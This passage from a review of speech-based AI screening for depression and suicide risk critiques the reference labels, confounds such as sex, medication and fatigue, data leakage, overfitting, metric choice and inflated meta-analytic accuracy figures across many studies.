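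Parkinson's disease affects the voice in some of the same ways as depression, and the reasons may be partly biological. Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues report that people with either condition have a lower second formant and incomplete closure of the vocal folds. Quatieri and Malyska started from the hypothesis that depression disrupts control of the larynx by affecting the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help control movement. Parkinson's disease impairs the same structures. If the hypothesis is right, we should expect the two conditions to produce similar voices, and measuring jitter more precisely won't separate them.

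Fatigue is harder to rule out because it is also a symptom of depression. Uy and colleagues found four studies of it. Gaur and colleagues found that HNR changed as people became tired overnight, and Greeley and colleagues found strong correlations between some speech features and fatigue in aviation. The PHQ-9 includes questions about tiredness and sleep, so a healthy person who has slept badly for two weeks can score up to three points for tiredness and further points for sleep. A classifier trained on these scores could partly be learning to detect tired voices.

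A combination of features might distinguish depression even if no single feature can. Lombardo and colleagues describe a classifier built to separate depression, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, generalised anxiety disorder and healthy speech. It reportedly identified 92% of generalised anxiety cases, but the study included only four people with that disorder. Since 92% of four is not a whole number, the figure must count pieces of recordings rather than people, and a buyer can infer almost nothing from it about how the tool would perform on anyone else.

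Pan and colleagues, as summarised by Uy and colleagues, found that voice features could separate depression from schizophrenia, but did poorly at separating people with depression from people with bipolar disorder who were between episodes and in a normal mood. People who were currently ill and people who were well were therefore hard to tell apart by voice. One explanation is that the features reflect something lasting, such as long-term medication or a general vulnerability to mood disorders, rather than how the person feels now.

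The effect of sedation may be the most important gap in the evidence. Sedating drugs could produce slow speech and long pauses, the two best-supported vocal signs of depression. Uy and colleagues found that studies recorded and controlled for medication inconsistently, so nobody can say how much of the difference in speech between patients and healthy people comes from drugs. The risk of mistaking a drug effect for depression is greatest when treatment begins. A patient who starts a sedating antidepressant may begin to speak more slowly within days, and a monitoring tool could report that their depression is getting worse just as the drug starts to help.

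## How the voice differs in people at risk of suicide

Researchers have found many differences between the voices of people at risk of suicide and those of other people, but the findings often contradict each other. In the most careful recent comparisons, sound alone separates the two groups only a little better than chance. None of the studies tests whether a voice tool can predict who will later attempt suicide.

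*Acoustic Analysis of Speech for Screening for Suicide Risk* (Min, Shin and colleagues, 2023) cites a review in which about half of the patients had denied suicidal thoughts in the week or month before they died. A measure that doesn't depend on patients disclosing suicidal thoughts could help clinicians find such patients.

Two reviews cover most of the research. *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (Marie, Machart and colleagues, 2025) includes 33 studies with between 16 and 1,179 participants each and a median of 67. *Detection of Suicide Risk Using Vocal Characteristics* (Iyer and Meyer, 2022) includes 21 studies and rates the risk of bias as high in 12 and moderate in nine. Fifteen of those 21 studies took their recordings from one of two American collections, so several teams probably analysed the same voices.

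Some of the accuracy figures in the reviews are unreliable. Iyer and Meyer's abstract gives a median accuracy of 95% for speech timing, but the body of the review gives 85.5%. For power spectral density, the distribution of sound energy across frequency bands, the abstract gives 90.3% and the body gives 81.5%. Marie and colleagues later cited the abstract's higher figures as agreeing with their own findings.

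### Who counts as "at risk"

Marie and colleagues accepted four definitions of "at risk": suicidal thoughts, a past attempt, a score on a questionnaire, or a clinician's judgement. These definitions select different people. In *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* (2021), Belouali, Gupta and colleagues counted veterans as suicidal if they gave any answer except "not at all" to the ninth question of the PHQ-9. *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers* (2025), a study of calls to a hotline in north-west China, defined its low-risk group as callers with suicidal thoughts but no plan. A person with suicidal thoughts but no plan could therefore be a positive case in the veterans study and a negative case in the hotline study.

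Iyer and Meyer judged that the high-risk group faced an imminent risk of suicide in only nine of the 21 studies they reviewed. The other 12 relied on cut-off scores from scales, including the Beck and Hamilton depression scales. In some of these studies, "high suicide risk" may mean little more than severe depression.

Several teams used interviews from Cincinnati Children's Hospital with 30 adolescents who came to the emergency department with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and 30 who had orthopaedic injuries. The two groups presumably also differed in depression, anxiety and general distress, any of which, rather than suicide risk, could explain a difference in their voices.

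### Conflicting findings on individual features

The table shows some of the results that Marie and colleagues collected, from studies led by Ozdas, Scherer, Venek, Figueroa Saavedra and Figueroa. Units and methods vary, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Feature | Speakers | Not at risk | At risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jitter | Men (Ozdas) | 0.0165 | 0.0217 |
| Jitter, held "ah" | University students (Figueroa Saavedra) | 0.42 | 0.83 |
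| Jitter, "ah" | Adolescents (Figueroa) | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| F0, reading aloud (Hz) | University students (Figueroa Saavedra) | 236 | 214 |
| F0 (Hz) | Adolescents (Venek) | 151 | 221 |
| F0, "ah" (Hz) | Adolescents (Figueroa) | 182 | 214 |
| First formant, "ah" (Hz) | Adolescents (Figueroa) | 638 | 695 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio, "ah" (dB) | Adolescents (Figueroa) | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Open quotient | Adolescents (Scherer) | 0.31 | 0.42 |
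| Spectral slope | Men (Ozdas) | −83.3 | −75.6 |

In Marie and colleagues' table, jitter doesn't separate the groups consistently, although they list it among the features that do. It was higher in at-risk men and students but lower in at-risk adolescents for four of the five vowels. Iyer and Meyer's pooled analysis found jitter 1.47 standard deviations higher in people at risk, but that figure came from a single task in the student study and predates the adolescent results.

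#### Pitch, sex and age

The findings on pitch also conflict. Anyone looking for a psychological explanation should first check whether the groups had the same mix of sexes and ages, because sex and age affect pitch far more than mood does.

In Venek and colleagues' study, the at-risk adolescents' voices were 6.6 semitones (more than half an octave) higher than the comparison group's. Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues' pooled difference for depression was about a fifth of a semitone. Venek's team used the Cincinnati interviews, in which the comparison group had orthopaedic injuries. If most of that group were boys whose voices had broken, that alone could produce the gap, but Iyer and Meyer's summary of the sample doesn't give a breakdown by sex.

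In Figueroa and colleagues' study, 13 formant measurements differed between the groups, and all 13 were 4 to 9% higher in the at-risk adolescents. A uniform difference like this suggests shorter vocal tracts rather than different tongue movements, so the at-risk group probably included more girls or younger speakers. The at-risk group's higher pitch could also explain its lower jitter.

Sex doesn't explain every result. Figueroa Saavedra and colleagues analysed men and women separately and found that at-risk speakers of both sexes had lower pitch when reading aloud, but only at-risk women did when answering an open question. An average of 236 hertz is oddly high for a sample that was 40% male, so the pitch measurements may need checking. Gerczuk and colleagues found that at-risk men sounded more agitated and at-risk women more subdued, but their study had only 20 participants.

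#### Breathiness and spectral shape

Several studies describe the voices of at-risk people as breathy. Scherer and colleagues measured the open quotient, the share of each vibration during which the gap between the vocal folds is open. Breathy voices have a high open quotient. The at-risk adolescents had higher values, but the study included only 16 people. Belouali and colleagues cite the same work as finding *lower* values in suicidal adolescents, so anyone relying on the result should check the original.

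Belouali and colleagues also describe suicidal veterans' voices as breathier, because the time between vocal fold closures varied more. That measurement is closer to jitter than to breathiness. Figueroa and colleagues found a higher harmonics-to-noise ratio in at-risk adolescents, which suggests less breathiness.

Ozdas and colleagues found a shallower spectral slope in at-risk men, which suggests a tense voice rather than a breathy one, but the evidence from spectral slope is not conclusive.

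The evidence on MFCCs is no more consistent. Belouali and colleagues found that the first, 11th and 12th coefficients changed less from moment to moment in suicidal speech, which they interpret as a duller voice. Min and colleagues tested 60 features in patients with mood disorders, and seven differed between suicidal and non-suicidal recordings at the 5% level, compared with about three expected by chance. Four of the seven were MFCCs (the first, fifth, 22nd and 27th). In patients whose suicidality had worsened, the same team found changes in the eighth and the 29th to 32nd. No coefficient appeared in both of the team's analyses, as one that tracked suicidality should have.

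### Veterans recording at home

Later papers often cite Belouali and colleagues' study as evidence that voice tools can detect suicidal thoughts. The team gave tablet computers to veterans with Gulf War illness, a long-term condition with many symptoms, and over a year asked them open questions about their health. They collected 588 recordings from 124 people, including 84 made when the speaker reported suicidal thoughts.

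The best classifier combined 11 acoustic features with four linguistic ones. The abstract reports a sensitivity of 86% (84% in the results section), a specificity of 70% and an AUC of 0.80. The best AUC with acoustic features alone was 0.78, so the linguistic features added little. The team kept each veteran's recordings together when dividing the data, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising a voice from its training data.

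The differences in individual voice features were small. The clearest, a flatter pattern of vocal energy, explained about 6% of the variation. Loudness and pause length, two of the better-supported signs of depression, did not differ. The team did not control for depression, so it is unclear whether suicidal veterans sounded different from equally depressed veterans without suicidal thoughts. The data could have supported that comparison, since each recording came with a full PHQ-9.

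### Calls to helplines

The highest AUCs in Marie and colleagues' review, 0.97 and 0.985, come from two studies of helpline callers by Iyer, Nedeljkovic and Meyer. As its title shows, the first study classified psychological distress, not suicide risk. The second reported an accuracy of 99.85% from 281 callers. Misclassifying just one caller would lower accuracy to 99.64%, so the figure must count fragments of speech instead of callers.

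According to the Chinese hotline study, the second of these studies analysed each short frame of speech independently and had no separate test set, so its classifier may have succeeded by recognising individual callers.

The Chinese team used a stricter design. They started with 525 calls about suicide and kept 164 in which the caller had made the level of risk clear and two raters agreed on it. High-risk callers had a plan and were preparing to act within 72 hours, or had attempted suicide in the past two weeks. Because the low-risk callers also had suicidal thoughts, the classifier had to separate callers by how urgent the danger was. The team extracted 273 clips in which callers talked about suicide and kept all clips from one call on the same side of the split between training and test data.

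With 50 basic features, including MFCCs, formants, jitter and shimmer, the best of four classifiers was right 49% of the time. With 50 features selected from the ComParE set, the best was right 75% of the time and the other three between 58% and 63%. The best classifier caught 76% of the high-risk clips, but the published percentages fit a test set with only 21 such clips, of which it caught 16. From sampling error alone, its true sensitivity could be from about 55% to 89%.

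The groups also differed in sex and age, which both affect the voice. Men made up 47% of the high-risk clips and 34% of the low-risk ones, and callers aged 12 to 18 made up 43% of the high-risk clips and 26% of the low-risk ones. Leaving out the two thirds of calls in which the risk was unclear probably made the task easier too. A working hotline can't leave those calls out, and they are the ones where a counsellor would most want help.

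### Change within the same person

Min and colleagues followed 104 patients in Seoul, most of whom had bipolar disorder, to see whether changes in a person's own voice would reveal worsening suicidality. They recorded clinical interviews at the start and after two, four, eight and 12 months.

The team first built an ordinary classifier to identify patients with severe suicidal ideation. It had an AUC of 0.62, even though it also used age, sex and past suicide attempts. At the first visit, 12 of the 68 high-risk patients had attempted suicide before, compared with none of the 30 low-risk patients, so past attempts may have contributed much of this modest result.

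The second classifier used changes in the voice to detect patients who had become worse, meaning that they had attempted suicide, injured themselves or scored at least 25% higher on a scale of suicidal ideation. A rise from 3 to 4 points therefore counted, but one from 15 to 18 did not. Over the first two months, 22 of 77 patients became worse, and the classifier had an AUC of 0.67.

The team then applied the same classifier to the next two months, and the AUC fell to 0.56. The classifier identified four of the 17 patients who worsened and wrongly flagged eight of the 38 who didn't. It was right for 62% of patients, while assuming that nobody had worsened would have been right for 69%.

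Medication may explain why the classifier did better in the first period. Patients who became worse had their antipsychotic dose raised on average, while the others had theirs lowered, and these drugs can change the voice. In the second period, dose changes did not differ significantly between the groups, and the classifier did little better than chance. Medication is a simpler explanation than a vocal sign of suicidality that lasted only two months, although this pattern doesn't prove that the classifier was detecting medication.

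### The SpeechWellness Challenge

In 2025, the first SpeechWellness Challenge gave competing teams the same recordings and the same test. *Dynamic Fusion Multimodal Network for SpeechWellness Detection* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the participants as 600 adolescents aged 10 to 18 from 47 schools in Guangdong, China. Half were at risk according to the suicide section of the MINI-KID, a structured psychiatric interview for young people. Each participant read a fable aloud, described a picture of a face, and answered a question about moments of extreme distress and how they managed them. Teams received recordings from 400 participants for training and 100 for development. The organisers withheld the labels for the remaining 100 for the final test.

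Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection*, won a competition with an accuracy of 74%. The test included only 100 people, so the true figure could be between about 65% and 83% because of sampling error. The winning score is also likely to be partly due to luck, because it was the highest of many.

The winning system, by Gao and colleagues, relied heavily on language. The team transcribed the answers about distress and used a large language model to check them for five things: self-harm, pressure from family or friends, social support, unhealthy ways of coping, and exercise. In cross-validation, these five yes-or-no features alone gave 65% accuracy, better than any of the team's single audio models. A combination of audio models scored 71% on the development set but only 54% on the final test, where guessing would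 score 50%.

Other teams had similar trouble. In *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025) combined voice and words, and their score fell from 68% in development to 54% on the test. Sun and colleagues had no access to the test labels, so they held out the development set for testing instead. Their models scored 48% with MFCCs, 49% with a spectrogram and 51% with the raw waveform. The organisers' eGeMAPS baseline scored 51% on the final test.

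These results are weaker evidence against voice analysis than they look. The organisers protected participants' identities with software that changed the timbre of every voice but preserved its prosody and rhythm. Timbre depends largely on the spectral envelope, so the challenge was a poor test of MFCCs and other spectral features. The conversion may also have replaced the natural irregularities that jitter and shimmer measure. The challenge was a fairer test of pitch and timing, but few of the published systems tested prosody separately.

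The at-risk group and the others differed in sex ratio here too. Among the 500 participants in the training and development sets, girls made up 76% of the at-risk group and 63% of the others. Labelling every girl as at risk and every boy as not at risk would have been correct for 56% of these participants, slightly higher than the accuracy of Gao and colleagues' audio models on the final test.

A larger study, *Towards Cross-Task Suicide Risk Detection via Speech LLM* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), used data from the same research programme, with 1,223 adolescents completing ten speaking tasks. The researchers trained a large language model that takes sound as input, so it could use both voice and words. Its average accuracy was 65.6%, in a sample where 53% of people were at risk. The best task was again the question about managing distress, at 75.8%. The reported accuracies are consistent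 with a test group of 77 people, which would give the best task's accuracy an uncertainty range of about 66% to 85%.

The reading tasks are more informative about the voice because everyone says the same words. Li and colleagues' model correctly classified 65.8% of people reading a passage and 63.2% reading single words. This suggests that sound carries some information about the label, though that information could include age, sex or reading fluency.

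### Separating suicidality from depression

Clinicians treating depression already know their patients are depressed, so a suicide-risk tool is useful to them only if it can identify which of those patients are suicidal.

Early results suggested that the voice might differ in people at risk of suicide. According to Marie and colleagues, Ozdas and colleagues used jitter and spectral slope to separate at-risk men from healthy men with 85% accuracy and from depressed men with 75%. But the study had only 30 men, and the recordings of at-risk men came from different collections than the rest. Differences between the recordings themselves could have helped the classifier.

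In *Speech-based identification of suicide risk in patients with MDD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much better test. All 248 participants had at least moderately severe depression and were patients at the same Beijing hospital. The team recorded everyone with the same device at the same distance, in interviews whose main questions did not mention suicide. They classified 92 patients as high risk, using both a clinician's rating and the patient's own answers.

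Acoustic features gave an AUC of 0.604, with a 95% range of roughly 0.53 to 0.68 for this number of patients. A questionnaire on the severity of depression did about as well, at 0.625, even after the team removed its question about suicide. The acoustic classifier may therefore have detected little beyond how depressed each patient was. Features of the patients' language gave a higher AUC of 0.687, which rose to 0.745 when the team added the questionnaire score.

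Some studies report higher figures by combining voice with other evidence. In *A Machine Learning-Based Case–Control Study on Suicide Risk Identification*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied people with depression or bipolar disorder. According to Liu and colleagues, the classifier from Lin and colleagues used both acoustic features and word frequencies, and reached an AUC of 0.80 when participants answered questions about negative material. Lin and colleagues warn that fatigue or illness can alter acoustic features and lead to misclassification.

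Results can also depend on small technical choices. For *Multiverse analysis of machine learning* (2026), Lyu, Tan and colleagues recorded 48 Chinese students who had screened positive for suicidal ideation and 48 who had screened negative. They analysed the same recordings in 1,764 reasonable ways, varying the feature scaling, feature selection and type of classifier. The AUC ranged from 0.508, which is close to chance, to 0.856, so a team that tried only one of these methods could in good faith have reported either a useless tool or a very good one.

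Differences in F0 and MFCCs were much more stable, remaining significant in 237 of 240 follow-up analyses. These results show that the two groups of students sounded different, but not why. The main screening questionnaire also covers despair and sleep, and the two groups were not matched for depression. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the differences probably reflect a mixture of suicidal ideation, depression, anxiety and general distress.

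### From present thoughts to future behaviour

Almost all of these classifiers estimate what a person would say or show in an assessment at about the time of the recording. Gao et al., Kim et al. and Li et al. all state that their results do not predict future suicidal behaviour. Iyer and Meyer cite a review of 50 years of research, which found that conventional risk assessments predicted suicidal behaviour little better than chance. A voice tool that perfectly reproduced such an assessment would predict it no better.

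Studies with follow-up visits do not show whether voice can predict later suicide risk. Liu and colleagues reassessed patients after four weeks, but they used the new recordings to classify risk at that visit, and tested only the language-based models. Min and colleagues' data included seven suicide attempts in the first two months, but their classifier compared recordings from the start and end of that period, so it could be run only after the attempts had happened.

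The closest evidence comes from the Silverman collection, one of the two collections that supplied most of Iyer and Meyer's studies. It contains therapy sessions and suicide notes recorded within hours to weeks of an attempt or a death. These recordings may well capture how a voice sounds shortly before a suicide attempt. However, researchers selected them because they already knew the outcome, and no one knows how many patients who sounded similar made no attempt. Spoken suicide notes are also very different from answers to everyday questions such as "How was your day?"

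To test whether a classifier predicts suicide attempts, researchers would have to record a large group, fix the classifier and its threshold, and then wait to see who made one. If 1% of participants made an attempt within a year, researchers would need about 6,000 people to observe 60 attempts, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about ten percentage points. Testing prediction of deaths would require a far larger group because they are much rarer. Li and colleagues' study, the largest described here, had 1,223 participants and did not follow them up.

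## Training a classifier and reading its reported accuracy

In the 105 studies that Maran and colleagues reviewed, speech classifiers for depression had an average accuracy of about 81% using each study's best result and about 66% using its worst. Developers make many decisions between recording speech and reporting accuracy, and most of these can raise the reported accuracy without making the classifier better at detecting depression.

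### The reference label

Most developers train on questionnaire scores because a questionnaire like the PHQ-9 takes about five minutes and needs no clinician, so a team can collect thousands. A structured diagnostic interview follows the official criteria for depression but requires a trained interviewer. At most 17 of the 105 studies Maran and colleagues reviewed used diagnostic criteria or this kind of interview, and eight did not report what label they used.

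Questionnaire labels can disagree badly with interview diagnoses. *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder* (Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2024) used 550 telephone interviews with 267 German patients who were in hospital for major depression or had recently left. A structured interview found current major depression on 28% of these occasions. The usual PHQ-9 cut-off correctly identified 66% of those cases and correctly ruled out current major depression in 80% of the others. These figures are well below the 88% that Kintsugi's developers cite for each measure, probably because current depression is hard to tell from depression that has only partly lifted.

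If a voice tool detected diagnosed depression perfectly in this group but its developers tested it against the PHQ-9, its sensitivity would appear to be only 56%, because 44% of the high scores came from people with no current diagnosis. A tool that matched the PHQ-9 perfectly would appear to have 100% sensitivity but would still miss a third of the depressed patients. Agreement with a questionnaire can show that a tool could replace it, but not that the tool is better or which of the two is right when they disagree.

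The errors of the tool and the questionnaire can also add up. Kintsugi Voice had a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5% against the PHQ-9. If the PHQ-9 is 88% sensitive and 88% specific, and the voice adds nothing about the diagnosis beyond the questionnaire result, the tool's sensitivity for diagnosed depression is

0.88 × 0.713 + 0.12 × 0.265 = 0.66

The same calculation gives a specificity of 0.68. The true figures could be higher if the voice carries information that the questionnaire misses, but only a study with diagnoses could show that.

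A diagnosis is also an imperfect standard. Maran and colleagues cite field trials in which clinicians using the current American criteria often disagreed about who had major depression.

Reported accuracy depends as much on the choice of participants as on the choice of label. Bauer and colleagues point out that many studies compare patients with healthy volunteers and leave out people with mild or lingering symptoms. Leaving them out makes the two groups easier to tell apart and raises the accuracy, but a clinic has to screen these people too.

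### Features and algorithm

A short list of acoustic features is easier to check than a learned embedding and needs less data, but embeddings may be more accurate. *TRI-DEP* (Nurfidausi, Mancini and Torroni, 2025) compared the two using different speakers for training and testing, and embeddings did better. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using speech samples in depression* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis, seems to have found the reverse. Neural networks given chosen acoustic features averaged 89% accuracy, while networks that worked directly from the sound or its spectrogram averaged 82%.

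These results don't necessarily conflict. An embedding comes from a network already trained on thousands of hours of speech, whereas a network that learns its features from a few dozen patients has much less training data. The difference that Liu and colleagues found is also uncertain, because it comes from comparing five studies with three, on different datasets, and the confidence intervals overlap.

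Classifiers trained on embeddings can easily overfit small datasets. The standard training set in DAIC-WOZ contains 107 interviews, and a large WavLM embedding describes each with 1,024 numbers. When there are more numbers than people, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence that the classifier can detect depression.

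The algorithm finds the boundary. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of 0.4 gives a 0.60 probability of depression. The penalty is −ln 0.60, or 0.51, if the person is depressed, and −ln 0.40, or 0.92, if not. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the sum of these penalties over all the training recordings. A support vector machine, used in 43 of the studies covered by Maran and colleagues, separates the groups with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A convolutional network detects local patterns in a spectrogram, much as similar networks do in photographs.

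More flexible algorithms can fit more complicated patterns, including ones that arise by chance. Maran and colleagues found that deep networks had the highest best-case accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' review, four studies compared a new deep network with older methods, and the new network performed better in all four. But these comparisons are rarely fair, because developers have more reason to tune their own method than the older ones.

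### Splitting the data and tuning

A well-designed study divides people into training, validation and test sets. The developers fit the classifier on the training set, choose between versions of it on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end. All of a person's recordings have to stay in the same set, as they did in the study of veterans.

Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, examined 66 papers that estimated PHQ-8 scores from DAIC-WOZ. Only 20 reported results on a held-out test set. The others reported results on the validation set, which developers commonly use to choose the final version of a model.

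Cross-validation is a reasonable alternative when data are scarce. The team divides people into, for example, ten groups, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, repeating until each group has been tested. This uses everyone's data, but it overestimates accuracy if the team also uses the ten test results to choose the settings. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the settings using only the nine training groups each time. Two of Maran and colleagues' 105 studies used it.

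Picking the best of many versions inflates accuracy even when every version is useless. If k unrelated classifiers each have a true accuracy of p, and the test includes n people, the best one will score on average about

p + z_k √[p(1 − p) / n]

where z_k is 1.87 for 20 classifiers and 2.51 for 100. With 35 people, half of them depressed, the best of 20 coin-tossing classifiers will score about 66%, and the best of 100 about 71%. With 3,500 people, the best of 20 would score under 52%. Versions of one classifier resemble each other, so the inflation in practice is usually smaller, but it always runs in the same direction.

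Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Frequency-Time Dual Domain Evaluation on Depression Diagnosis*, tested many settings on MODMA, a Chinese dataset of 23 patients and 29 healthy people. They tried speech segments of 1 to 10 seconds, a range of feature sizes, five network designs, three depths, at least two filter sizes and five patterns of spacing within the filters. Changing the spacing alone moved accuracy between 81.6% and 86.0%. They describe a training group of 42 people and a test group of ten, with no third group for choosing between networks. The 86.0% must be the share of speech segments classified correctly, since accuracy across ten people can only change in steps of ten percentage points. With ten people, a result of that size is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to 97%.

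Luck in dividing the data can matter just as much. In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues (2026) ran one simple classifier 50 times, changing only the seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices. The classifier gives each recording the most common label among the five most similar training recordings, so the seed affected only who was in which group. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 76%, and a team that ran the classifier once could have published either figure. Of the 66 papers that Danylenko and Unold examined, 54 reported a single run.

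Bauer and colleagues avoided most of these problems. They chose one method in advance (a support vector machine on wav2vec features), tuned it within each training group and kept speakers separate. The classifier had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 62%, an average of 66%, which ranged from 59% to 75% across the ten test groups. On the same patients, the PHQ-9 cut-off averaged 73%, and so did a classifier that combined voice with the PHQ-9 answers, so adding voice did not improve on the questionnaire alone. The recordings were compressed telephone audio, and a different method might have done better. But the 66% figure is a fairer guide to performance in treated patients than the many higher figures from teams that tried several methods and reported the best result.

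### The metric

Accuracy is easy to understand, but it can look good even when a classifier misses most depressed people. Liu and colleagues list a DAIC-WOZ study by Chlasta and colleagues in which the classifier had an accuracy of 78% but a sensitivity of 14%, so it missed six of every seven depressed people. The accuracy was this high because most participants weren't depressed, and the classifier was correct for everyone who wasn't.

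Two simple measures expose this problem. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and Youden's J is their sum minus one:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A J of 0 is no better than chance and a J of 1 is perfect. J is 0.14 for Chlasta and colleagues' classifier, 0.32 for Bauer and colleagues' classifier, and 0.45 for Kintsugi Voice when its middle band is left out.

Sha and colleagues used J in their own test on Bridge2AI, a collection of voice recordings from specialist clinics in North America. About 13% of the 773 people with depression data scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. One classifier was 78% accurate with a J of 0.01, whereas labelling everyone healthy would have been 87% accurate. Across four types of classifier, J for depression never exceeded 0.08. None of the 11 acoustic measures examined, including jitter, pitch variability and speaking rate, had a correlation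 with depression stronger than 0.08.

This negative result is important but narrow. Participants read a set passage, the team did no tuning, and the clinics recruited people with conditions that included voice and neurological disorders, which can alter the same features as depression. The result shows that the standard features fail in a mixed group of patients, not that the voice contains no sign of depression.

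Computer scientists often report the F1 score, which combines precision with sensitivity (which they call recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on how common depression is in the test group. A classifier that flags everyone has an F1 of 0.67 if half of the people are depressed and 0.46 if 30% are. Luo and colleagues' network had an F1 of 0.87 on MODMA, where half of the test group was depressed, and 0.63 on DAIC-WOZ, where about 30% of participants are. They partly attribute the drop to DAIC-WOZ's reliance on a single questionnaire, but some of it could come from the lower share of depressed people. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed groups, reduces this problem.

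Tools that predict a score instead of a category usually report the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual scores. On the 24-point PHQ-8, Danylenko and Unold's own audio model had an error of 5.00 for people who were not in its training data. Predicting the average training score for everyone gave an error of 5.15. A buyer needs this kind of comparison to judge whether a tool's reported error is any better than a simple guess.

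### What the pooled figures mean

The table gives the averages from three meta-analyses. The second is Liu and colleagues' review of deep learning, and the third is *AI-driven speech biomarkers for disease diagnosis and monitoring*, which covers 96 studies of 20 diseases.

| Results pooled | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 depression studies, best results | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
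| 105 depression studies, worst results | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Deep learning for depression, best study for each of 8 datasets | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Speech and psychiatric disorders, 11 studies | not given | 0.80 | 0.77 |

In each of the first three rows, accuracy lies outside the range between sensitivity and specificity. No single classifier could have produced these results, because accuracy is a weighted average of the other two measures. Maran and colleagues took the highest value of each measure separately, so a study's sensitivity may come from a version that flags nearly everybody and its specificity from one that flags hardly anybody. The 0.84 and 0.83 therefore overstate what a clinic could get from one tool at one threshold.

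Maran and colleagues pooled both extremes to show how much results vary and to counter the habit of reporting only the best ones. The low figures aren't a fair estimate either, because they include weak methods tried only for comparison. They also come from fewer studies (for accuracy, 65 compared with 86). The accuracy of a well-chosen classifier probably falls between the two, but flaws in a study's design can inflate its worst result as well as its best, so even 0.66 isn't a guaranteed minimum.

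#### Heterogeneity above 90%

Meta-analysts measure disagreement between studies with I², the share of the variation in results that sampling error does not explain:

I² = (total variation − sampling variation) / total variation

The best accuracies ranged from 0.29 to 0.99, with an I² of 96.7%. This means they varied about 30 times as much as they would if every study had measured the same true accuracy and the results differed only because of chance differences in who took part.

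A high I² makes the average a poor guide to any particular tool. The 95% confidence interval around the average of 0.81 is narrow, from 0.79 to 0.83, but it shows only how precisely the average is estimated. Its width and the number of studies imply that individual results have a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, so a new study of the same kind could easily report anything from about 0.6 to nearly 1.

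Maran and colleagues looked for the cause in ten characteristics of the studies, including the label, language, speaking task and sample size. They had eight outcomes, so there were up to 80 comparisons. About four would reach the 5% level by chance, and four did. Three of those concerned the type of speech feature, and the strongest (p = 0.004) may be real. Features based on the Teager energy operator, which treats airflow in the vocal tract as non-linear, did best, but only eight studies used them.

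#### Risk of bias

Maran and colleagues rated 50 of the 105 studies (47.6%) at high risk of bias in at least one domain, such as the choice of participants or the analysis. They write "more than half" in their discussion, which doesn't match their count. Many other studies gave too little information to judge. Only 23 studies clearly analysed everyone they had enrolled, and 85 did not show that the recording and the depression assessment took place close enough in time.

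The standard checklist for rating risk of bias in such studies, QUADAS-2, predates most machine learning and can miss the faults typical of it. Liu and colleagues gave their eight pooled studies an average of 3.3 out of 4 for risk of bias and called their quality high. Sha and colleagues re-examined all 25 studies in that review and found that 12 had tested on data that overlapped with the training data, or were at high risk of having done so.

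#### The best study from each dataset

Liu and colleagues' 87% is higher than Maran and colleagues' 81% largely because of how Liu and colleagues selected studies. They found 25 with usable figures but pooled only the most accurate one for each dataset, eight in all. Sixteen of the 25 used DAIC-WOZ, with accuracies from 54% to 97% and a median of about 78%, but only the study with 97% was included in the average.

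That study also supplied 663,978 of the 670,585 test samples in the meta-analysis. Its samples are fragments of speech from a dataset of 189 people. Leaving the study out hardly changed the average, because the method gives studies similar weights when their results disagree this much. But counting fragments instead of people makes the evidence look thousands of times larger than it is. Liu and colleagues also found signs that small studies with poor accuracy were less likely to be published, which would push the average up further.

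In the review of 96 studies, speech classifiers had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.83 for cognitive disorders, and 0.81 and 0.83 for movement disorders. Their specificity for psychiatric disorders was lower, at 0.77, as we might expect if depression affects speech less directly than dementia or Parkinson's disease does. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and 50 of the studies had fewer than 100 participants.

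### How much comes from sound and how much from words

When a tool uses both sound and words, a single accuracy figure doesn't show how much each contributed. Only 15 of the 105 studies in Maran and colleagues' meta-analysis used words, so its averages mostly reflect sound. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of spoken and written language and found an accuracy of 0.80, almost the same as the best acoustic results. Balanced accuracy, which fewer studies reported, averaged only 0.71. The two meta-analyses cover different people and choose results differently, so the similar accuracies don't show whether sound or words work better.

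Comparisons between classifiers are more useful when they are tested on the same recordings. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, by Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026), tested three classifiers on DAIC-WOZ. One used WavLM embeddings of the participant's voice, one used the participant's words, and one used 24 measures of turn-taking, such as the delay before an answer and the silence within it. On the test group, the voice classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.545, and the other two each had 0.631.

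The team then combined the three probabilities:

p = w₁ p_sound + w₂ p_text + w₃ p_timing

The weights had to add up to 1. The combination that scored best on the validation group gave sound a weight of 0, text 0.3 and turn-taking 0.7, so the final system did not use the voice embeddings. It scored 0.804 on the validation group and 0.669 on the test group.

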